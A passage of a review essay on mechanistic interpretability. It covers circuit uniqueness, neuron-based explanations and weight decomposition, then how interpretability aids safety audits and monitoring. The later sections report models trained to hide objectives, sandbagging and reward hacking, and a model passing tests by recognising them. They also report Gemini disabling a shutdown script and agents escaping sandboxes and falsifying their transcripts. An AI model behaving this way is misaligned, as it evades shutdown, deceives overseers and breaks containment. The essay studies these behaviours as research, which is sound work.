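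The two studies agree where they can be compared. Sequence completion is a copying task, much like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used, and all nine of its pairs transferred both ways. Overlap between connections again predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for those that transferred one way and 45% for those that didn't transfer at all.

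### Every subset of twelve neurons

Many demonstrations intervene on a group of neurons and report that the answer changed. For example, when Goodfire removed 18 neurons selected from an attribution graph of Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary, using different groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them.

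The questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", had two steps. Yavuz replaced the activity of the 12 neurons with their activity on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on 28 of 32 questions. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but on only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs a fresh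 test.

If the neurons' effects just add up, we would also expect to find separate subsets that each change the answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2.2, any five neurons are enough to change the answer, and the 12 contain two subsets of five with no neurons in common. If the lead is 3.2, a subset needs seven neurons, so any two such subsets must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases. In the real models, a scaled sum of single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variance between subsets, so two separate subsets that change the answer need not be two mechanisms.

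A second experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without holding the information that distinguishes one answer from another. In Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero on two-choice questions about capital cities, and the right answer's lead fell by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had no such effect, and zeroing the same 12 also reduced the lead on new questions. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The model relied on their activity, but that activity was nearly the same on every question, so the model wasn't using it to tell Paris from Stockholm, which the comparison with random neurons was too weak to reveal.

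### Stable circuits and specific circuits

How unique a circuit looks also depends on the size of its parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested two properties that a task's circuit should have. Most of the same parts should matter from one example to the next (consistency), and removing the circuit should damage its own task more than others (specificity). They used six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and built each task's circuit from the parts that mattered on at least half of 1,000 examples.

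Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent but not specific. With the attribution method EAP-IG, a task's circuit covered a median of 89% of the components that mattered on a single example. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers that probably do general work for many tasks.

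Circuits made of single neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage than removing another task's, but the task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a single example. Neither type of unit gave a diagram that was both stable and specific to a task, so a researcher would have to choose units according to which property they wanted.

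The choice of attribution method affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did. At the level of attention heads and MLP layers, the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23%, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. At least one of the methods must be ranking components by something other than their role in the task.

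### A redundant model or a loose test?

Two different circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well because the model has two complete routes to an answer, in which case each circuit is a correct but partial description. Or the tests may be too weak, so that many sets of connections pass whether or not the model uses them in that way.

Removing the circuits from the intact model can help distinguish these possibilities. If each circuit is a complete route, the model should keep the behaviour when either one is removed and lose it when both are. Chen and colleagues' two circuits don't fit this pattern. When the researchers removed either one, the model chose the right name only about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, even though more than nine tenths of the other circuit remained. Both circuits probably depend on some of the 96 connections they share, though removing over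 a thousand connections could also disrupt the model in other ways.

Another way to distinguish true alternative circuits from accidental ones is to apply a stricter test, which only the true ones should pass. Chen and colleagues tried this with a different search method. When circuits only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the figure rose to 34%. Part of the variety therefore came from the first test being too lenient. The two thirds that still didn't overlap could be real redundancy, or differences that an even stricter test would remove, such as one that also compared intermediate activations.

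Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations for finding different circuits: noise in the search, several small circuits that describe the same function, and real redundancy in the model. They find direct support for the first two and say that only removing several circuits in a targeted way could establish the third. Current evidence suggests that when the type of prompt is fixed, much of the variation comes from choosing different connections within a shared mechanism. The evidence for separate mechanisms is stronger when the prompts differ, as in the tests by Rai and colleagues.

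### Do attribution graphs have the same problem?

None of these studies tested attribution graphs directly, and some of the ambiguity doesn't apply to such graphs. A circuit search can return a different circuit each time it runs, but an attribution graph follows from an exact calculation once the transcoder and the prompt are fixed. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can't blend the mechanisms of different prompts.

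But the transcoder is one of many that training could have produced. The two graphs for the MIT licence show that different transcoders can give incompatible explanations of the same prediction. Researchers can't choose between these explanations by checking how well they match the model's output, because error terms make every local replacement model match it exactly. Researchers also make choices of their own when they prune the graph and group its nodes by hand.

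The closest evidence comes from Li and Subramani, who repeated their tests with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits of features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. If transcoder features behave the same way, the features in the graph for one prompt may be mostly absent from the graph for another prompt of the same task. Feature splitting could explain this, as with the "during" features that each covered only some contexts. In that case, two graphs with different features might still describe the same mechanism, and comparing them feature by feature would exaggerate the difference.

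Researchers could test this directly by training several transcoders on the same model, changing only the random initialisation, and drawing their graphs for the same prompts. They could then use each graph to predict how the original model would respond to a set of interventions. If graphs with different features led to the same correct predictions, they would probably be describing the same mechanism. If the predictions differed, the model's actual responses would show which graphs were wrong.

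## Would explanations built from the model's own neurons or weights be more faithful?

A model has only one set of neurons and weights, whereas researchers can train many different transcoders on it. An explanation built from neurons or weights uses the model's own parts instead of a transcoder's approximation, so it needs no error nodes to account for what the approximation misses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that researchers can follow neurons throughout a model's training without fitting new features at every stage. The obvious drawback is readability. Researchers turned to learned features because there seemed to be too many neurons, with meanings too muddled to interpret.

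Using real units doesn't guarantee a correct account of causes, though. To calculate how much one neuron contributes to another, researchers still have to get past the nonlinear steps, and they usually do so by freezing them. Part of each neuron in a Llama model computes the function

SiLU(x) = x × σ(x)

where σ(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The usual calculation treats σ(x) as a constant. At x = −2, σ(x) is about 0.119 and the output is −0.238. If x rises to −1.9, the real output falls to −0.247, but the frozen version predicts a rise to −0.226. A graph of real neurons can therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong.

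### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Circuits made of neurons used to look far larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora's team attribute this partly to what researchers had counted as neurons. An MLP layer first computes one activity per neuron, and a matrix then turns these activities into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Much of the earlier work compared SAE features with the entries of that vector. A single active neuron can change most of those entries, so one neuron can be counted as thousands. When the researchers used the neurons' activities instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

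The rest of the gap came from the attribution method. The standard method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron step by step from its value on a counterfactual prompt to its real value and averages the gradients along the way. The team used ten steps, each requiring a backward pass. They then switched to RelP, which needs only one backward pass through a version of the model with frozen attention patterns, normalisation and SiLU gates. This version is similar to the local replacement model used to build an attribution graph, but it keeps the model's own MLP layers.

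The researchers tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence types, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons chosen with RelP were enough for a circuit score close to 1 when everything outside the circuit was set to its average activity. Ablating the same neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits built from SAE features were no sparser than the neuron circuits.

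The researchers ran these tests on the original model, so the frozen version could have affected which neurons they chose but couldn't have inflated the scores. They also repeated the Dallas question on an instruction-tuned version of the same model and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the answer.

Two hundred neurons is a small number, but this is an easy case. The score compares the singular and plural forms of one verb, so anything that favors both forms equally cancels out. Neurons outside the circuit also keep their average activity, which supplies much of what the test sentences have in common. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not with the cross-layer transcoders used in most attribution graphs.

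### How many neurons does a model need at once?

In Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers kept only the strongest activations among the chosen experts' neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

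A rise of that size is modest but noticeable. If the original loss were 2 nats, it would grow by about 0.058 nats, typically making the correct token about 6% less probable.

The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons count as removable. This model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once the shared expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough for the same loss.

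The same post repeats the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many per token.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
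|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Bigger models are therefore sparser in relative terms but harder to draw. For comparison, the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token. The CLT was also much less accurate than a model whose loss has risen by 2.9%, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, but they give an idea of how much a reader would have to look through.

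In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed thresholded neurons, meaning neurons that count only when their activity is above a set level. Yet Arora's team needed only about 200 neurons. The way each team selected neurons helps to explain this apparent contradiction. A threshold high enough to leave a few hundred neurons discards most of what the model needs. Arora's team instead picked neurons for their effect on one choice between two words, regardless of how active they were, and left the others at their average activity.

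The attribution method matters too, since neurons still lagged somewhat behind SAE features until the switch to RelP. The choice of model may also matter, since the 2025 comparison used Anthropic's own models and the later studies used Llama and Qwen. Separating these causes would require comparing neurons and transcoders on one open model, with the same number of units, selection method and interventions. I read the existing evidence as showing that transcoders give a shorter description of everything the model does on a token, while neurons can describe a narrow contrast just as briefly as transcoders.

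### Does a neuron have one meaning?

A small circuit is useful only if people can tell what its parts do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents study individual neurons, write a short description of each, and test the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
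- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token. Putting the simulated activity in place of the real one repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "about Colorado" rules out most random text. The simulation is harder because it must predict the right activation strength at the right token, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter, because neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range. They also found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are polysemantic.

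Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

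In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that a neuron's label in a graph doesn't have to change with the layer that receives its output.

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a vector will eventually promote by averaging the model's slopes over many token positions. According to Anthropic, some positions have slopes so noisy that they corrupt the average, and a later version of the lens works mostly by discarding those positions. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on how good the lens is. It also leaves out neurons that write unrelated concepts on different occasions, which was the original complaint about polysemantic neurons.

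*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has one meaning, such as whether it fires on related inputs, has a short description or plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, fires on unrelated inputs but arguably plays a single causal role.

### "Already clean"?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, makes the most ambitious claim for neurons. Cammarata argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found an image model whose car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later neurons to recover. He now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

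His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role extends from one pattern to related ones, like a branch growing offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. He also blames the design of early image models. After ordinary improvements to the architecture of one of them, InceptionV1, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

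Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. The share of whole neurons with one job could be lower, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two poles with one job each. He stresses that the numbers depend on how far into the weak activations a reader looks and on what counts as one job.

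Researchers were divided over the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

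Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict. Someone could label every neuron and still not understand how the model works, because most of its behaviour comes from how the neurons combine. Cammarata's case is weaker where it relies on recursive generalization, since a chain of small, sensible steps can connect almost any two topics and so could explain nearly any mixture after the fact. Watching a neuron develop during training gives better evidence, because the steps then have to appear in order. Predictions on new text, like those of Tigges and colleagues, are better still.

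There is some direct evidence against using neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in the image model AlexNet gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. AlexNet is an old design, though, so Cammarata could reply that later architectures have fixed the problem.

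inneratom-ai raises a different doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in an expert can look selective because the router sends that expert only certain tokens. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It is also unknown, as testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes, whether the techniques work on companies' closed models.

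In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text and to steer open models. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harm less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, possibly because the relevant information is spread over more neurons than were selected.

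### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Even if neurons are readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects to find it in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is much greater. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. She thinks superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than it saved.

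If she is right, neurons are good units for describing what the MLP layers do, but the connections between them still pass through a channel shared with many other signals. A large weight from one neuron to another may therefore be only interference, as in the one-layer model whose 331 million connections Turner and colleagues examined.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition also uses the original model, but it divides the weights instead of the activations. Researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They train the parts to add up to the original matrix, and so that, on any given input, switching off all but a few of them leaves the model's output nearly unchanged.

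A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to see how this works:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

A semicolon separates the rows. On the input (1, 1), the first part outputs (4, 4) and the second outputs (0, 0), so the second is unnecessary. On (1, −1), the first outputs (0, 0) and the second outputs (2, −2), so only the second is needed. If the data contain mainly these two inputs, each part does a separate job. We could also split the same matrix by columns:

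[3 1; 1 3] = [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3]

These parts also add up exactly, but both are necessary on both inputs, so training would prefer the first split.

The parts of a decomposition add up to the model's real weights, whereas a transcoder may compute something different from the layer it imitates. But infinitely many sets of parts add up to the same weights, and the choice between them depends on the data and on which parts can be switched off. In the example, if the data contained mainly the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column split would be preferred instead, because it needs only one part for each input and the first split needs both. Decompositions therefore have the same uniqueness problem as circuits, and the same problem with ablation when parts can compensate for each other.

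In the dispute about neurons, Linsefors cites an early result from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a decomposition that found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the MLP layers performed many more computations than they have neurons, we might expect more active parts than neurons. The result supports Linsefors but doesn't settle the dispute, because a method trained to use few parts could have merged or missed some.

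### Training a model to be readable

A developer can also change the model. To make its weight-sparse transformers, published in November 2025, OpenAI forced almost all of the weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, mostly on computer code, researchers could then cut the model down to small circuits with readable parts. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss.

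At a fixed size, making the weights sparser made the model less capable, although larger models offered a better trade-off. The researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has hundreds of times more weights. Circuits found in a sparse model also don't explain a model that a company has already deployed.

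Guide Labs chose a lighter constraint for Steerling-8B, training it with a layer of labelled concepts between the transformer and its output (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). An automatic pipeline had reduced hundreds of millions of tags to more than 33,000 concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. Every logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder. As an invented example, "Austin" might get 2.5 from "Texas", 1.5 from "state capitals" and 0.5 from the remainder, for a logit of 4.5. Switching off "Texas" would lower the logit to exactly 2.

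This design seems to reduce performance only slightly. The researchers trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of compute and found a small penalty that stayed fixed as compute increased. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through them.

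Madsen and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful only if certain conditions hold, and they want training to enforce those conditions. They argue that in ordinary models, nothing ties an explanation's variables, labels and interventions to the computation behind the prediction. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word to measure its influence gives the model a familiar kind of input, unlike many ablations in ordinary models.

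But the concept layer comes after the transformer. It shows that "Texas" supported "Austin", but not how the model got from "Dallas" to "Texas", or whether it took that step before reaching the answer. This design leaves that part of the computation to an ordinary transformer, and it is the part an attribution graph tries to explain. The sum can also be exact when a label is wrong, if a concept called "Texas" carries other information that helps the prediction.

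### Attention, backups and labels in any units

Attention is hard to explain whichever units researchers choose. RelP freezes attention patterns, as attribution graphs do, so a neuron circuit also omits why a head attended to one word and not another. Explaining an attention score through pairs of query and key units would be harder with neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token, so a single score could involve up to about 80 billion pairs, compared with 10,000 for 100 active features per token.

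Redundancy is a property of the model, so better units of explanation can reveal it but not remove it. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, which is encouraging for interpreting the routes the model uses. But this doesn't show which routes were necessary, and a backup that is inactive in the normal run is no easier to see among neurons than among transcoder features.

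Large neuron graphs also still have to be grouped and labelled, and these steps involve much of the human judgement in attribution graphs. ADAG traces neurons, and for the question about leftover pills, two of its labels suggested the opposite of what the groups did. A label such as "medication safety deflection" is a guess about what a neuron's output vector is for, even though the vector itself is part of the model.

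## What has interpretability contributed to safety work so far?

Safety researchers can test auditing tools by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In one such "auditing game", Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams investigating the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

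SAEs seem to have helped. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mentions extracting a hidden goal as one thing they have been useful for. But the game also introduced a technique that needs no access to a model's internals. An investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in that role the model may reveal what it learned to hide as an assistant. So the teams' success can't be credited to interpretability alone. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

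### Thousands of automated audits

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and no one can play the same game twice. Sheshadri's team therefore replaced the human investigators with an AI agent. The team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

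The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With 13 sets of tools and 16 attempts per model, there were more than 11,000 investigations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
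| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. Most of their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

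Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest target models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had only weak training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

SAEs made a large difference in one case. An agent investigating a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 investigations using ordinary chat. With an SAE, the agent noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about them, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16. But forcing the first words of the model's replies, using the helper's prompts, revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16, so an auditor could have found it without an SAE.

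The agent also failed to use good evidence. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent followed up with general questions about code. Honesty steering hurt the investigations, because steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour and the agent followed these false leads.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to interpretability. The SAE tool read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts, whereas the helper model could write new prompts in response to the agent's hints. A bias that appears only when the user works at Anthropic may barely affect activations on generic prompts, and no internal tool helped find it. The comparison may also favour interpretability, because behaviours planted by narrow training can be easier to read from activations than ones that develop in ordinary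 training. None of the tools was an attribution graph, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about graphs.

### Detecting harmful requests

Companies also want to detect known problems, such as requests for help with something harmful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAE features were good at this. They compared them with a linear probe, which computes

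score = w · x + b

where x is the residual stream and w and b come from training on labelled examples. A probe uses every number in the stream, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

The study used Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts, which combined harmful requests with harmless instructions. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the classifiers' training data.

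The probe ranked the unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 out of 1. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features combined could fit it and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

The problem arose partly because the SAEs lost information. A probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream performed worse than one trained on the stream itself, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not represent it with a small set of features.

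SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this before training the final classifiers, so the probe's near-perfect score is partly due to an SAE. Smith and colleagues note that simpler methods had found similar faults elsewhere.

The team gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and others on removing knowledge from models and steering them. They were also pessimistic about transcoders, which the experiment did not test. A probe only detects a property that someone has already labelled, so its success doesn't show that it could replace an attribution graph.

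Probes have since gone into use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers, investigating agents and people. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (gaming an evaluation instead of doing the task) and describes probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

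### DeepMind's turn to measurable problems

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now choose a problem that matters for safety and a "proxy task", a measurable version of that problem on current models. They regret having spent much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because nobody knew what a given reduction would make possible.

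They advise trying the easiest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. They then changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. The experiment tested whether confusion explained the alarming behaviour, without examining the model's internals.

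The policy allows attribution graphs. Nanda and colleagues say that a researcher who already has trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily draw the graphs should treat them as a standard tool. They object to building complicated methods without checking whether simpler ones work.

One objection in the comments on the post is that the most important scientific advances could rarely have been justified beforehand by their practical use. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do. They also describe a different approach at Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team explores a behaviour freely and uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. Under both approaches, an explanation should eventually yield a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

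### When a model knows it is being tested

Nanda and colleagues' first example comes from Lindsey's team. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

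This evidence would have been hard to get through conversation alone, because the model might recognise any prompt designed as a test. The rise to 8% shows that the original 0% couldn't be trusted, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering can create behaviour as well as reveal it, as the false confessions in AuditBench show. SAE features did no better than ordinary steering at this task.

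Anthropic's auditors examined Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that describes activations in sentences. The tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activation.

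In the audit, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked the cases with independent methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. The two copies could in principle learn wording that reconstructs the activation well but misleads a human reader. On an automated auditing task with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines, even without access to the model's training data.

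### Investigating incidents

Companies have also begun to use evidence from model internals after something goes wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Lindsey's team has put considerable work into investigating real incidents, including cybersecurity incidents involving Claude and one during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Such investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation drove its decision.

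In another major incident, investigators had only the agents' text to examine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

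The investigators had no way to query the main model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or OpenAI's. Evidence from the model's internals might not have settled the matter, though. Henry also notes that the DeepMind team thinks most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments, as in this case.

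### Anthropic's shift, and reasoning that stays unwritten

In an update published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the team that developed attribution graphs had changed its priorities. The team had mainly been trying to decompose models completely into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misalignment they don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

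Models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more.

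The change reflects a judgement about what will be useful soon, and it would make sense even if attribution graphs were perfectly faithful. A monitor has to check enormous numbers of tokens using little compute for each, while a graph explains one token and takes a person a long time to read. Graph-like methods may still help researchers find causes, as in the study of how harmful requests change Haiku's multiple-choice answers.

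### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, is a good example of a coarser tool. It lists the words that an activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. It doesn't explain how the model arrived at them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) defines one matrix for each layer k:

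J(k) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_k(t)

Here h_k(t) is the residual stream at layer k and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same position or a later one. J(k) is therefore an average of Jacobians, taken over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then treat the result as if it were the model's final vector:

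word scores = softmax(W · norm(J(k)h))

W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final vector into logits, and norm is the usual normalisation.

Averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it on one prompt. For example, a "Texas" direction might have a slope of 3 towards "Austin" on a question about state capitals and 0 on two other prompts, but a slope of 1.5 towards "Texas" on all three. On the first prompt alone, "Austin" has the larger slope. Averaged over all three prompts, the slope is 1 towards "Austin" and 1.5 towards "Texas", so the lens labels the direction "Texas".

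In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output didn't mention such plans. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test, and ablating these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. This supports the earlier result on Sonnet 4.5 with a different kind of intervention. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. The researchers knew what to look for in these two models, but in an unfamiliar model, "reward" could mean many things.

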